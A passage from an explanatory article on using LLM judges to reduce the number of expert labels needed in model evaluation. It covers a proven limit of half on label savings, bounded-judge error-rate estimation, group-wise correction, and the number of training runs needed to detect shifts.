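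share saved = J² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / [acceptance × (1 − acceptance)]

In the example where graders accepted 80% of answers in both fields, using their judgments could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to 70% in the strong field but only about 13% in the weak one.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving can't exceed half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. If a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge recognises 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the saving is at most 39%. High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee any saving, because a judge that accepted 90% of that model's answers at random would agree 82% of the time and save nothing.

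In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, graders could not halve the number of expert verdicts needed, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit also applies to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model they grade. For the researcher with separate samples, graders less accurate than the model could cut the 2,500 expert verdicts to 1,250 at best.

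The proof still allows some ways around the limit. If judging is easier than answering, a judge can be more accurate than the model it judges. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. Researchers can also divide the answers into groups and sample each group separately, although in their tests this rarely saved more than half of the labels either.

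The proof also doesn't cover methods that accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the judge's rates to a range that the expert labels make plausible. If experts find 20 wrong answers and the judge accepted 12 of them, the range for its false positive rate is about 47% to 71%. This rules out estimates, such as 20%, that might fit the rest of the data.

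The method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't restrict the judge's rates. The gain was largest when expert labels were scarce. If the allowed range excludes the judge's true rate, it introduces a bias that more data won't remove. A very wide range makes little difference.

Shen and colleagues also grouped answers by how confident the judge was and estimated the judge's error rates in each group. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the alternative would need up to about 43% more labels to match it.

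Lee and colleagues similarly suggest estimating a judge's error rates separately for groups of answers it may treat differently, such as long and short ones, then correcting each group's score and averaging the results. In chemistry, a researcher could separate questions about very dilute acids from the rest. Otherwise, a change in how often such questions appear could look like a change in the model. She should average only within a field, because averaging across fields would remove the gap she wants to measure.

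None of these methods reduces the number of training runs needed. Two runs on the same verdicts can end with different error rates because of chance in training, and grading more answers doesn't remove that variation. Suppose error rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. To detect a 10-point shift reliably, a researcher needs about four runs on judgments and four on the truth if only the weak field varies, and about eight of each if both fields vary independently. She can divide the expert verdicts among the runs, but she has to pay for training each time.
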